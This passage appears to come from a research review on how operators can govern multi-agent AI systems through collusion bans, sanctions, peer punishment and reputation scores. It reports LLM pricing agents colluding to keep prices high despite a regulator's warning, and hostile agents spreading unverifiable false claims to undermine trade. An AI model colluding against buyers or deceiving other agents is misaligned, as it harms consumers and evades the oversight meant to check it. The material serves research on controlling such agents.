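The choice of model cannot fully explain the disagreement, because GPT-5 Mini produced opposite results in two of the studies. In Keppo and colleagues' market, the instruction lowered the prices set by patient pairs from 57% above the competitive price to 29% below it. In the two-product market, GPT-5 Mini's mean tier was higher with the prohibition than without it.

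The rule was probably much easier to follow in the pricing game, where an agent can avoid collusion by lowering its price. In the two-product market, even a competing firm produces mostly one product, and the prohibition set no threshold for too much specialisation. It also included an instruction to choose the quantities that maximised the firm's own profit, so firms had to decide how to reconcile the two.

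The measure of collusion may have missed some compliance. A firm could respond to the ban on restricting output by making more of its main product, which would lower prices for buyers without improving the firm's tier. Total profit was 4% lower with the prohibition, which fits this explanation but doesn't establish it.

The texts also differed in what they required. Keppo and colleagues told the agents to avoid collusion, which made avoiding it part of their task. Garra's warning said only that a regulator was watching and that sustained high prices "may trigger intervention or penalties", without forbidding anything. No penalty ever came in that treatment, so agents had 300 periods to discover that the threat was empty.

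Agents can also overreact to a rule. The patient GPT-5 Mini pairs that were told to avoid collusion charged 1.04 for a product that cost 1 to make, earning about a tenth of the competitive profit. Agents told to care only about current profit charged almost the same price without being told to avoid collusion. The model seems to have switched to aggressive price cutting instead of working out a competitive price. An operator that needs its agents to remain profitable should tell them what to do as well as what to avoid.

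In all three studies, the prohibition was in place from the start. A prohibition may be less effective once agents have a long record of profitable collusion in their prompts, or more effective if it reaches every agent at once and leads each to expect the others to stop. An operator can test this easily by adding the rule after prices have settled.

### Revising sanctions while the system runs

An operator rarely knows in advance how much agents gain from a practice or how they perceive the risk of a fine. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues dealt with this by comparing several versions of their system in small trials and repeating the best one on another family of models. They then kept the rules fixed. Fines rose for repeat offenders, but the schedule of fines did not change in response to the results.

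*Runtime revision of sanctions in normative multi-agent systems* (Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz, 2020) proposed a method for changing sanctions while the system is running. The system records its operating conditions, which rules agents obey or break, and whether it meets its overall objectives. It uses these data to build a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how the variables depend on one another. It then uses the network to estimate how likely it is to meet its objectives when agents obey a rule and when they break it.

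These estimates help distinguish a weak sanction from a bad rule. If the system does well when agents obey but they often disobey, a stronger sanction should help. If the system does no better when they obey, a stronger sanction would only add cost. To decide how much to change a sanction, the method also uses an estimate of the agents' preferences to work out what penalty would make them prefer to comply. In tests with a traffic simulator, the method quickly found the best revisions of the initial sanctions.

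The method assumes that agents respond rationally to sanctions, which is a safer assumption for simulated drivers than for language models. An operator can test it by checking how large a fine must be before behaviour changes. In the two-product market, a fine imposed on half of all violations should work once it exceeds 712. If firms stop colluding only when it exceeds 1,000, they are acting as if the chance of being fined were about 36%. The operator could then improve detection or publicise past fines before raising the amount again.

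An operator can also misread its monitoring data, because bad behaviour causes penalties. Garra points out that the regulator's deductions are high partly because prices have been high. An operator that looked only at the correlation could conclude that penalties raise prices. To avoid this, it can set different penalties for similar groups and give agents time to adjust before comparing the groups.

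The operator can use the same procedure to withdraw a penalty. After violations stop, it can lower the fine in some groups, keep it in others, and continue to monitor both. If the first groups remain competitive at a fine of zero, the operator no longer needs to pay for enforcement there. It should keep monitoring for a while, since firms that learned to collude without instructions could do it again.

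## Punishment by peers in Melting Pot and among language-model agents

Agents that punish each other can do some of the operator's enforcement. They may notice violations that a central monitor misses, and the operator doesn't have to prove a case or collect a fine. But the agents then decide what counts as a violation, and if they punish anyone who departs from a harmful convention, that convention becomes harder to leave.

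### Melting Pot and Allelopathic Harvest

Much of the evidence on learning agents comes from Melting Pot, a set of multiplayer games that DeepMind developed to test how trained agents cope with unfamiliar partners. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes the second version, which has more than 50 games and 250 tests. Researchers can train a population in a game for as long as they like. They then mix some of its members with unfamiliar agents and measure what those members earn without further training.

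The game most relevant to conventions is Allelopathic Harvest, named after the way some plants suppress the growth of others. Sixteen agents share a field of 348 berry plants, which starts out one third red, one third green and one third blue. It works as follows:

1. In each step, an unripe berry ripens with a probability of 0.000005 times the number of plants of its colour.
2. An agent eats a ripe berry by walking over it. It earns 2 points for its favourite colour and 1 point for any other. Eight agents prefer red, eight prefer green, and none prefers blue.
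3. An agent can change the colour of an unripe berry. The agent then takes on that colour itself, so others can see what it last planted. Eating sometimes resets the agent to a neutral colour.
4. An agent can zap another with a short-range beam. The first zap freezes the target for 25 steps and marks it. A second zap within 50 steps costs the target 10 points and removes it for another 25 steps.
5. After 2,000 steps the episode ends, and the next one starts with an even mix of colours.

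If agents eat every berry as soon as it ripens, an even mix of colours yields about 25 berries per agent in an episode, while a field of a single colour yields about 76. Most of the gain comes after one colour fills half the field, when each agent gets about 28 berries. At four fifths, each gets 50. The first agents to plant a colour therefore do a lot of work for a small return, and the work is wasted if others plant a different one.

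Planting also takes time that an agent could spend eating, while everyone benefits from a field that ripens faster, so each agent would rather leave the planting to the others, even if they all like the same colour.

Two of the Melting Pot tests start from an established convention. Four agents that prefer red join twelve residents that mostly plant green in one test and mostly plant red in the other. These tests can show whether newcomers go along with a convention, but not whether a reward or penalty would change it, because the residents have already finished learning.

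An agent can also score well in these tests without benefiting the group. Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024) report in *Melting Pot Contest* on a competition with four games, including Allelopathic Harvest. Eight of the 23 teams in the final round beat the best earlier method across 51 unseen tests, but high-scoring teams often left the agents they met worse off. In one of the other games, two agents from the same team removed the only stranger and then shared the territory. An operator should therefore measure what all the agents earn, including those it did not train.

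### How groups changed colour without a push

Köster and colleagues used an earlier version of the game with 24 agents and five colours. In their longer training runs, 11 agents preferred red, and the other 13 formed three smaller groups, each with a different favourite. Each group first learned to plant its own colour. Later, the agents that preferred blue began to plant red, and eventually those that preferred yellow did too.

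No change in rewards, penalties or rules triggered these switches. The agents kept learning, and red ripened faster because it was already common, which probably made planting it worthwhile even for agents that preferred other colours. The switches are weak evidence that a group can leave a settled convention by itself, since yellow had only ever been a secondary colour.

Agents stopped adding to the leading colour once it covered about 58% of the field. Beyond that point, each did better by eating and leaving the rest of the planting to others. Agents that start with a field of one colour don't replant it, so they can maintain a complete convention that they would not build.

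This limits what a temporary payment for planting could achieve. Once agents have learned to plant the same colour, they may keep planting it without pay until it covers about 58% of the field. The operator would have to pay in every episode to get the rest planted, because the colours reset each time and the last part of the work is a social dilemma.

Köster and colleagues also varied how much agents earned for their favourite colour. A minority of eight could shift the field towards its colour against a majority of 16 if its members earned enough extra from it. Minorities whose members all earned 3 points for their favourite usually did better than those whose members earned between 2 and 5 points, with an average of 3, although the researchers had expected a few agents with high rewards to lead the others. While a convention is forming in a game like this one, an operator may therefore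 do better to spread a reward evenly than to concentrate it on a few first movers.

An easier way to influence the outcome was to make one colour brighter. When four groups of equal size competed, the brightest colour won. As with the rewards, the researchers set the brightness before training started, so the result doesn't show that brightening a colour would make it replace another that had already spread.

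Conventions in this version were firmer when the researchers disabled zapping. Agents could zap rivals to drive them away from berries, and they had no particular reason to zap those who broke a convention. So the ability to punish doesn't support a convention by itself.

### Learning what the group punishes

Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) gave agents a motive to punish the same behaviour as the rest of their group. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, agents keep their rewards private but share a record of who punished what:

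1. Whenever an agent has another within range of its beam, the record stores what it saw and whether it zapped.
2. Each agent uses the record to train its own classifier, a program that predicts from an image whether the group would zap the agent in view.
3. An agent receives a small internal reward for zapping when its classifier predicts disapproval. It receives an internal penalty, twice as large, for zapping when the classifier predicts approval.
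4. The agents learn how to eat, plant and zap from all of these rewards and penalties, and from being zapped themselves.

Zaps are much rarer than decisions not to zap, so the training procedure gives the two kinds of event equal total weight. As a result, a well-trained classifier predicts disapproval of any behaviour that agents punish more often than average, even if they usually let it pass. Suppose the record looks like this:

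| Agent in view | Share of encounters | How often it gets zapped | Classifier predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last planted blue | 60% | 2% | Approval |
| Last planted red | 20% | 6% | Disapproval |
| Has not planted recently | 20% | 8% | Disapproval |
| Average | | 4% | |

Agents now get a reward for zapping red planters and a penalty for zapping blue ones. A small difference that may have arisen by chance therefore grows, and agents learn to plant blue to avoid being zapped. Vinitsky and colleagues call this a bandwagon effect. It helps agents agree on a colour and discourages them from leaving the planting to others.

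In 20 runs of Allelopathic Harvest, the most common colour covered more than half of the field on average when agents had the classifier, a larger share than with ordinary learners. Agents with the classifier also earned more, even counting the points they lost to zaps. Results were similar in ten runs of a second game, in which agents have to agree on which of two kinds of pollution to clean up before apples will grow.

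The total number of zaps stayed about the same in Allelopathic Harvest and rose in the cleaning game. The improvement therefore came from a change in whom the agents punished. Agents that stopped planting, or that planted the second most common colour, were more likely to be punished than those that planted the most common one.

The public record contributed to this result. In the cleaning game, agents that learned only from punishments they saw themselves did better than ordinary learners but worse than agents with access to the full record. An operator that wants peers to enforce a convention consistently can therefore help by publishing their punishment decisions.

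### When the group settles on the wrong colour

The bandwagon effect can spread a bad convention as easily as a good one. If agents happen to plant a lot of blue early on and punish those who don't plant, their classifiers learn to label blue as approved. Several of Vinitsky and colleagues' runs ended with mostly blue fields, although every agent preferred either red or green.

The payoffs alone would make it hard to leave an all-blue field. This table shows what each agent earns per episode as red replaces blue, if the agents share all ripe berries equally.

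| Share of plants that are red | An agent that prefers red earns | An agent that prefers green earns |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76 | 76 |
| 33% | 50 | 42 |
| 50% | 57 | 38 |
| 67% | 76 | 42 |
| 100% | 151 | 76 |

Ignoring the effort of planting, an agent that prefers red gains from each additional red plant only once more than a third of the field is red. For an agent that prefers green, the threshold is one half. The agent that prefers green also gains nothing from a complete move from blue to red, because it likes the two equally, and it earns less during the move. An operator would have to compensate these agents or find another way to win their support.

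A bonus for eating red berries can lower both thresholds but can't eliminate them, because almost no red berries ripen when there are only a few red plants. With a bonus of 8 points per berry, an agent that prefers green would still lose points from the first few red plants and would start to gain only at 10%. To start the change, the operator would have to reward agents for planting red.

Peer punishment adds to these losses. An agent that plants red and receives two zaps in quick succession loses 10 points, about 13% of what it would earn over the whole episode in an all-blue field. It also loses up to 50 steps in which it could have been eating.

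Fields that were mostly one colour changed little over the last 250 million steps of training. Mostly blue fields drifted slightly, which the researchers suggest may be because no agent prefers blue. A convention that every agent dislikes may therefore be somewhat weaker, but the drift did not restore a better one.

Each classifier also stops learning after 50 million steps, so later entries in the public record can't change which behaviour an agent expects the group to punish. The researchers found this freeze necessary in the cleaning game because earnings rose sharply and then fell again when the classifiers kept learning. One possible reason is that once agents stop doing something, the classifiers get no new examples of it and stop labelling it as disapproved. Another is that agents still zap cooperative partners at random while exploring, and the classifiers learn from these mistakes.

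### Changing what agents punish

The blue fields illustrate Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson's 1992 argument that punishment can stabilise almost any behaviour, whether or not it benefits the group. An agent does best to conform if it would lose more from punishment than it would gain by departing from the practice. The others will keep punishing if the group also punishes those who fail to punish.

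*Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster et al., 2022) found that punishing a harmless action as well as a harmful one helped agents with a ready-made classifier learn to enforce and obey rules, because it gave them more practice. An operator that removes a pointless rule like this while agents are still learning could therefore weaken their enforcement of useful ones.

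In the game of Old and New, suppose agents on Old punish any partner on New by taking 5 points from it. An agent then does better on New than on Old only once 80% of the group is on New, compared with 60% without punishment. The next table shows how punishment affects the first agent to leave Old.

| What agents punish | Points lost | What an agent gains by leaving Old alone |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | −3 |
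| Playing New | 2.5 | −5.5 |
| Playing New | 5 | −8 |
| Playing New | 10 | −13 |
| Playing Old | 5 | 2 |

Harsher punishment strengthens the old convention. Reducing it helps agents switch, but one that switches to New alone still loses at least 3 points. If the agents instead take the same 5 points from anyone who plays Old, each of them does better by switching to New. As with a fine, they can stop punishing once well over 60% of the group plays New.

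The same applies to agents that learn from a public record. In the example above, halving every rate of punishment also halves the average, so the classifiers still predict approval of blue and disapproval of red. Doubling the points lost per zap doesn't change their predictions either. The operator can change the predictions only by changing which agents get zapped more often than average.

It could do this by adding its own judgments to the record. If these raised the recorded rate for blue planters from 2% to 7.5%, the average would rise to 7.3%. The classifiers would then predict disapproval of blue and approval of red, whose rate would still be 6%. They would continue to predict disapproval of agents that hadn't planted recently.

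This would work only while the classifiers are still learning. In a settled group, the operator would have to restart the classifiers' training, let the agents adapt and then freeze the classifiers again. The results from the cleaning game suggest that leaving them unfrozen for too long would be risky. If the operator can't change the agents' software, it would be better to intervene before the freeze or to use a method that doesn't depend on the classifier, such as payments for planting.

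The operator also needs a way to find out which behaviour the agents should punish. *The emergence of division of labor through decentralized social sanctioning* by Yaman, Leibo and colleagues (2022) describes one possible method. In their simulations, agents learn to choose roles such as hunting or cleaning. Hunting brings in food. Cleaning earns nothing, but it protects everyone's food from the effects of waste. A table sets how much an agent in one role gives to or takes from a neighbour in another.

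The search starts with a random table, changes it at random and keeps a change if the group earns more. The resulting tables rewarded agents for taking on useful roles that would otherwise earn them too little. An operator could use the same kind of search to decide what agents should punish.

The agents in this model must apply the table, whatever it contains. Yaman and colleagues note that such compulsory sanctions can steer learning towards any behaviour. The search produces useful rules because it selects for the group's earnings. If it selected for something else, such as the number of agents in one role, the agents would enforce the resulting rules just as reliably.

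In these experiments, no one announced new rules after a convention had settled. Announcing them to all agents at once could spare early adopters the old punishments, but only if the agents expect their partners to follow the new rules.

### Who pays for punishing

An agent usually gives something up when it punishes another. In Allelopathic Harvest, an agent that zaps can't move in the same step, so it may miss a berry. If the punishment helps maintain a useful convention, everyone benefits, including agents that never punish. Each agent therefore has an incentive to leave punishment to the others, which is called the second-order free-rider problem.

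Both models avoid the problem by design. Vinitsky and colleagues' agents earn an internal reward for punishing what their group punishes, and Yaman and colleagues' agents have no choice about whether to punish. An operator that can't rewrite its agents could imitate the internal reward by refunding the cost of punishments that fit the published rules and charging agents for those that don't.

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) let language-model agents decide whether to pay for punishment. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, seven copies of a model play 15 rounds of a public goods game. At the start of each round, each agent joins a group that allows sanctions or one that doesn't. It receives 20 tokens and decides how many to contribute to its group's pool. The pool grows by 60% and the members share it equally, whatever they contributed.

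Agents that chose sanctions then receive another 20 tokens, which they can keep or use on other members. Each token they spend either gives another agent 1 token or takes away 3. Everyone ends the round with 40 tokens if nobody contributes or uses sanctions, and with 52 if everyone contributes everything and nobody punishes.

When all seven agents are in the same group, an agent that contributes 20 tokens gets back only 4.6, so it loses 15.4. The other six can make contributing worthwhile by each spending one token to punish an agent that gives nothing, which takes 18 tokens from it.

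A single agent that pays for all six gains 4.6 tokens a round if the punished agent starts contributing fully. It recovers its cost only if the change lasts at least two rounds, while the five other members gain the same amount without paying. The agents' labels also change every round, so a punisher can't check whether a particular agent has improved.

### Language models mostly prefer rewards

In this game, an agent needs far fewer tokens to create an incentive by punishing than by rewarding, since it would take 16 tokens of reward to offset the loss from contributing fully. Yet every model used rewards more often than punishments, unlike the people in the 2006 experiment by Gürerk and colleagues on which the game is based. The fourth column of the table adds the gains from the pool to the 40 tokens that agents would otherwise have. Rewards don't affect this total, because they only move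 tokens between agents.

| Agents | Average contribution | Average earnings per round | Earnings if nobody had punished | Punishments per reward | Choices of the group with sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | not available | not available | 1.66 | 93% in the final rounds |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 46.8 | 51.2 | 0.06 | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 41.4 | 48.9 | 0.50 | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 45.7 | 48.6 | 0.05 | 98% |
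| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 48.1 | 48.2 | 0.00 | 98% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 37.0 | 47.5 | 0.88 | 70% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 41.5 | 46.6 | 0.71 | 100% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 43.7 | 45.6 | 0.22 | 43% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 43.5 | 45.5 | 0.08 | 48% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 39.8 | 43.2 | 0.60 | 28% |

Punishment appears to have reduced earnings for several models. Each token spent on it destroys four tokens, one from the punisher and three from the target. Agents using o3-mini with high reasoning contributed 12.6 tokens on average but earned less than the 40 they would have had if all of them had done nothing. Llama agents contributed the most, but GPT-4o agents earned more because they almost never punished. An operator should therefore judge peer punishment by how much agents earn as well as how much they cooperate.

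Sanctions may not have caused the high contributions, because agents chose their group in every round and those that joined the group with sanctions may already have been more willing to contribute. GPT-4o agents contributed about 14 tokens with hardly any punishment, although they may have been responding to the rewards or to the possibility of being punished.

Punishment also did little to change the behavior of agents with rigid habits. With medium reasoning, o3-mini agents always joined the group with sanctions and punished fairly often, but kept contributing roughly half of their tokens. This is the experiment's closest example of a settled wasteful practice, but it differs from a convention because each agent would earn more by contributing nothing unless the others rewarded it for contributing or punished it for not doing so.

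Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues emphasise that all the models trained for extended reasoning contributed less than the others. The o1-mini agents wrote that contributing nothing would maximise their own payoff. However, the researchers ran the experiment in early 2025, tested reasoning models only from OpenAI, and tested o1-preview and o3-mini with high reasoning only once. Much newer models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, often paid to help a partner in the QUERY game even when it reduced their expected earnings. The 2025 results are therefore a poor guide to how readily current models cooperate.

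### Whether agents respond to being punished

Peer punishment can move a group only if agents change their behaviour after being punished or after seeing others punished. Teo (2026), in the working draft *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, raises doubts about whether smaller language models do this. Teo tested six sizes of the open-weight model Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. In the public goods game, groups of four play ten rounds, and each contributed token returns 0.4 tokens to every member.

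People in this game usually contribute about half of their tokens at first and then gradually give less, unless they can punish each other. The models' contributions stayed level or rose at every size. They contributed more when the game had no fixed end than when it did, but they didn't cut their contributions in a round they knew was the last. Teo concludes that they choose a level of cooperation that fits the general type of game and don't revise their beliefs about the other players as they play.

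If so, punishing such an agent in one round may have little effect on what it does in the next. An operator can test this by comparing agents that contributed the same amount in the same round, only some of which were punished. If the punished agents don't contribute more afterwards, harsher punishment would mostly waste tokens. Stating the rules clearly in the prompt may work better, because it can influence an agent's choice from the start. Teo's draft covers only one family of models from 2024, so the operator would need to run the comparison with its own agents.

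A public goods game is a social dilemma, so agents would probably contribute less after sanctions ended. The naming game would be a better test of whether peer punishment can change a convention permanently. Once a group had settled on a letter, the experimenter could announce a replacement and let each agent give up 1 point to take 160 from any partner that still used the old letter. An agent that expected this punishment would score higher with the new letter even if its partner kept using the old one. But the first punishers would have to punish partners for using a letter that the whole group still used, and the experiment would test whether any agent would give up a point to do that.

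## Reputation systems

An agent that punishes another usually lowers its own payoff, whereas one that refuses to help an agent with a bad record keeps what it would have given up by helping. Reputation systems make use of this difference by turning each agent's past acts into a score that other agents use to choose partners or decide whom to help. An agent with a bad score therefore earns less without being fined.

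Game theorists call this indirect reciprocity: one agent helps another, and a third agent later helps the first because of it. An operator can set three parts of such a system:

- what it records, such as whether an agent helped and whom it met
- the scoring rule, which turns recorded acts into good or bad standing
- who sees the scores

### Two scoring rules

Suppose agents meet in random pairs, and each can give up c of its own payoff to give its partner a benefit b. If b is greater than c, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Anastassacos, García and colleagues (2021) study this game in *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning*, with c = 1 and, in most experiments, b = 5.

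In its simplest form, image scoring depends only on whether the agent helped. Stern judging also depends on the partner's standing.

| What the agent does | New standing under image scoring | New standing under stern judging |
|---|---|---|
| Helps a partner in good standing | Good | Good |
| Refuses a partner in good standing | Bad | Bad |
| Helps a partner in bad standing | Good | Bad |
| Refuses a partner in bad standing | Bad | Good |

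An agent that refuses to help a badly rated partner loses its good standing under image scoring but keeps it under stern judging. Of the two rules, only stern judging therefore gives agents a reputational reason to keep refusing such partners.

### How often others must recognise an agent

Suppose everyone else helps partners in good standing and refuses those in bad standing, but can see a partner's score only with probability q. When they can't see it, they treat all partners alike. An agent in good standing then receives b more often than one in bad standing, and the difference averages q × b in its next meeting. Helping a well-rated partner costs c and secures this advantage, so it pays when

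q × b > c, or q > c/b.

The chance of being recognised, q, must exceed the cost of helping, c, divided by its benefit, b. With b = 5 and c = 1, q must exceed 20%. If the agents may never meet anyone again, q must also include the chance of a next meeting.

The next table uses a recognition chance of 50%, which makes good standing worth 2.5 points. It adds this to the cost of helping.

| Partner's standing and scoring rule | Agent helps | Agent refuses |
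|---|---|---|
| Good, either rule | 1.5 | 0 |
| Bad, image scoring | 1.5 | 0 |
| Bad, stern judging | −1 | 2.5 |

Under image scoring, an agent that gains by helping well-rated partners gains just as much by helping badly rated ones. But if everybody helps badly rated agents, a bad score has no consequences and agents no longer have a reason to help. Under stern judging, each agent does better by helping partners in good standing and refusing the rest, so the behaviour that makes scores matter is stable.

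Occasional scoring errors widen the gap. Suppose all agents refuse badly rated partners, and the system assigns the wrong standing 0.1% of the time. Under stern judging, about 0.1% of agents are in bad standing at any moment. Under image scoring, agents who refuse a badly rated partner become badly rated too, so errors accumulate. After about 350 rounds, a quarter of the agents are in bad standing, and the share eventually approaches half.

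False reports weaken the incentive just as wrongful fines do. If the system records 20% of helpful acts as refusals and 20% of refusals as help, good standing is worth 60% as much, and the chance of recognition must exceed 33% instead of 20%.

### Learning to use a score

Even under stern judging, never helping anyone is an equilibrium, because good standing is worthless if nobody acts on it. Helping well-rated partners is therefore a convention with a tipping threshold. If a share y of the group acts on scores and the rest never help, good standing is worth y × q × b, so the threshold for y is c/(q × b). With perfect recognition and b = 5, it is 20%.

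Anastassacos and colleagues tested whether ten agents that learn by trial and error would find this convention. They imposed stern judging from the start and ran 10,000 episodes of 200 meetings each. At b = 5, the agents cooperated barely more than they did under a rule that gave everyone a bad score. At b = 10, cooperation reached about 40%. Models in which agents copy successful neighbours had predicted 70% or more at b = 5.

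The researchers then added agents that always helped well-rated partners and refused the others. Cooperation rose abruptly once these fixed agents made up 20% of the group, and the learners came to follow the same strategy. This is close to what the threshold predicts, since a learner in a group of ten meets a fixed agent 22% of the time if there are two of them, but only 11% of the time if there is one. The agreement could be partly luck, because the researchers varied the number of fixed agents only at b = 5.

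If the threshold explains the result, an operator could remove the fixed agents once enough learners had adopted their strategy, but would have to keep the scores, because without them the game is an ordinary prisoner's dilemma again.

Anastassacos and colleagues also tried rewarding each agent partly for what its strategy would earn against a copy of itself. Cooperation rose to at most 75%. Some agents helped partners labelled 1 and others helped partners labelled 0, since the labels had no built-in meaning. Combining this reward with 5% fixed agents raised cooperation to at least 90%. An operator of language-model agents could establish which label means "good" with less effort by explaining the labels in the prompt.

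Agents found it much harder to agree on a scoring rule of their own. Randomly chosen agents judged each meeting, so the learners had to learn how to judge as well as whom to help. When half the group were fixed agents, cooperation among the learners reached only 30%. Adding the self-play reward raised this to 80%. In about 75% of cases the agents settled on image scoring. The paper describes the outcome as a stable equilibrium, but by the calculation above, an agent would earn more by also helping badly rated partners. The fixed agents and the extra reward may have kept the outcome stable.

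### Reputation in human and artificial groups

Reputation can also be based on how much someone contributes, instead of a good or bad label. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups* (McKee, Hughes and colleagues, 2021) compared people and learning agents in Clean Up, a game in which five players collect apples from an orchard. Apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clean a river. In the identifiable condition, each player had its own colour and everyone could see how much each had recently cleaned. In the anonymous condition, the other players all looked alike, and people saw only their own cleaning record.

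*Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (Hughes, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) is a later account of the same experiment, which involved 120 people in 24 groups and 120 artificial agents for each condition.

| | Anonymous | Identifiable | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: points per group | 982 | 1,227 | +25% |
| People: steps spent cleaning | 337 | 396 | +18% |
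| Agents: points per group | 339 | 604 | +78% |
| Agents: steps spent cleaning | 299 | 422 | +41% |

Identifiable groups also took turns at the river more often, and groups that took turns earned more.

The researchers built a concern for reputation into the artificial agents. Each agent lost reward for cleaning less than the group average, and lost about a fifteenth as much for cleaning more than the average by the same amount. In the anonymous condition, the agents received very noisy information about one another's cleaning. The result shows that missing records can undermine such a motive. It does not show that agents without the motive would respond to a public record.

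The human results don't isolate the effect of reputation either, because players could also punish each other, giving up 4 points to take 40 from another player. Visible identities make it easier to punish those who never clean. Players did report caring more about what others thought of their cleaning when their own identities were visible.

### Records without a rule

Language models can read a partner's record in the prompt, but they don't necessarily know what to make of it. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared reputation with three other ways of supporting cooperation, using six models and four social dilemmas:

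- Repetition: agents keep meeting the same partner and see what it did before.
- Reputation: agents change partners every round and see the new partner's last three rounds. In a fuller version, they also see what that partner's earlier partners had done.
- Mediation: agents can let a third party act for them, following a published plan that they have voted for.
- Contracts: agents can agree on payments to each other that depend on what they do.

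The table gives average payoffs, scaled so that 0 is what agents earn if all defect and 1 is what they earn if all cooperate. For the last column, the researchers simulated users gradually switching to whichever models earned most.

| Mechanism | Average payoff | After users switch models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | not calculated |
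| Reputation, fuller record | 0.23 | not calculated |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Reputation was the weakest of the four mechanisms, although Tewolde and colleagues prove that each can sustain full cooperation in theory. In their prisoner's dilemma, cooperating costs 1 and gives the partner 2, so the threshold for sustaining cooperation is 50%. Agents had an 80% chance of another round, and their partners always saw their record. They had an incentive to cooperate if enough agents acted on it, but universal defection was still an equilibrium.

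The models cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record yet. They defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners that had just defected, so a good record earned an agent more cooperation than a bad one, but less than having no record. The models also cooperated more when another round was less likely, the opposite of what the recognition condition predicts.

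A likely reason is that the agents had records but no scoring rule. Each had to decide for itself whether a past defection was an unprovoked refusal or a fair response to a bad partner. The fuller record gave them more information for making this judgment, but average payoffs were slightly lower with it, by less than the reported margins of uncertainty. Tewolde and colleagues leave reputation systems with explicit rules to future work. An operator could test one such rule, stern judging, by putting the rule and the resulting scores in the prompt. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, so the operator should run this test on its own agents.

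### A public score in a marketplace

In the marketplace that Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, simulate, the operator does supply a rule. Eighteen agents running on DeepSeek-V3 each produce one of three goods and need the other two. An agent can accept a trade and then keep its own goods. Everyone sees each agent's score, which starts at 1 and changes after every trade:

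new score = 0.9 × old score + 0.1 × outcome

The outcome is 1 for a completed trade and 0 for a broken one. This is a gradual form of image scoring, since it does not use the partner's score.

The researchers added programs that always cheat: four after round 50, eight in total after round 100 and 16 after round 150. The table gives honest agents' average earnings.

| Condition | Rounds 1–50, no cheaters added | Rounds 151–200, 16 cheaters | All 200 rounds |
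|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
| Public scores, and agents can cut or request links | 339 | 336 | 1,352 |
| Messages only | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
| Contracts | 271 | 287 | 1,130 |
| Public scores | 283 | 256 | 1,105 |

Agents with public scores earned 9% less than agents that could only exchange messages. They earned less even before any cheaters arrived, so the cheaters can't explain the whole difference. The scores may have added little, because agents in every condition could see how their own past partners had behaved and could warn others publicly.

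Ng and Shen ran each condition only once, and chance could explain a gap of this size. In their separate series of attacks on mediation, the first attack raised honest agents' earnings by 14%, while the strongest lowered them by 13%. Mediation did well both here and in Tewolde and colleagues' comparison, but contracts did not, because negotiating them took several steps and agents completed far fewer trades.

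The formula also lowers a cheater's score slowly. An agent that starts at 1 and breaks every trade keeps a score above 0.5 until its seventh trade. If it can then register under a new name, its score returns to 1. If a new identity costs k, an agent loses at most k from a bad score, so a reputation system can deter it only if k is greater than what it gains by cheating. Starting newcomers at a low score stops cheaters from escaping a bad score this way, but honest newcomers then have to earn a higher one.

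False reports can do harm even when the record is accurate. In the strongest attack, hostile agents cited real trades and added claims about motives, for example that a partner was saving its best offers for someone else. Honest agents could check the trades but not the motives. In rounds 51 to 100, honest agents traded with each other 28.5% less than when the hostile agents sent no such messages. The researchers tested this only in the market with mediation, but agents that rely on gossip to judge one another would have no better way to check such claims.

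### Reputation through gossip

*Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) presents RepuNet, a system in which each language-model agent keeps its own ratings instead of relying on a central score. After each meeting, an agent writes a short description of its partner and gives the partner a rating from −1 to 1. It also rates itself, decides whether to stay connected to the partner, and may tell others about the meeting. Listeners then update their own ratings.

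In a prisoner's dilemma, a resource-sharing game and an investment game, cooperation lasted with RepuNet but collapsed without it. Cooperative agents formed clusters and cut off those that exploited others. Ng and Shen cite a rise in cooperation from 19% to 85% for this system. Removing any one component lowered cooperation, so the ratings alone don't explain the whole effect. This result and the higher earnings in the marketplace where agents could cut links suggest that a score is more useful when agents can act on it by changing partners.

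The agents preferred to pass on good news. Whether this is a problem depends on how they treat strangers. If they refuse to help strangers, an agent gets help when they hear good news about it, and the system can work with little other information. If they help strangers by default, only bad news changes how they treat an agent, so one that exploits others can go unnoticed for a long time.

### Changing a rule that agents already follow

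An existing reputation system can protect a bad convention. Suppose the agents choosing between Old and New also do each other favours worth 5 points, but only for partners in good standing, and they recognise a partner's standing half the time. Good standing is then worth 2.5 points a round. If using Old earns good standing, an agent that switches to New alone loses these 2.5 points as well as the usual 3, or 5.5 in total. If the operator changes the rule so that using New earns good standing, the loss falls to 0.5. If agents recognise standing more than 60% of the time, an agent gains by switching alone, provided the others act on the new scores.

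Scores earned under the previous rule can delay the change. Under the marketplace formula, an agent that has always used Old has a score of 1 on the day the rule changes, and its score stays above 0.5 for six more rounds of using Old. An agent that moved to New early and fell to 0 under the previous rule needs seven rounds to climb back above 0.5. Until then, agents do favours for the wrong partners. An operator that has stored agents' acts as well as their scores can avoid this by recalculating every score under the new rule.

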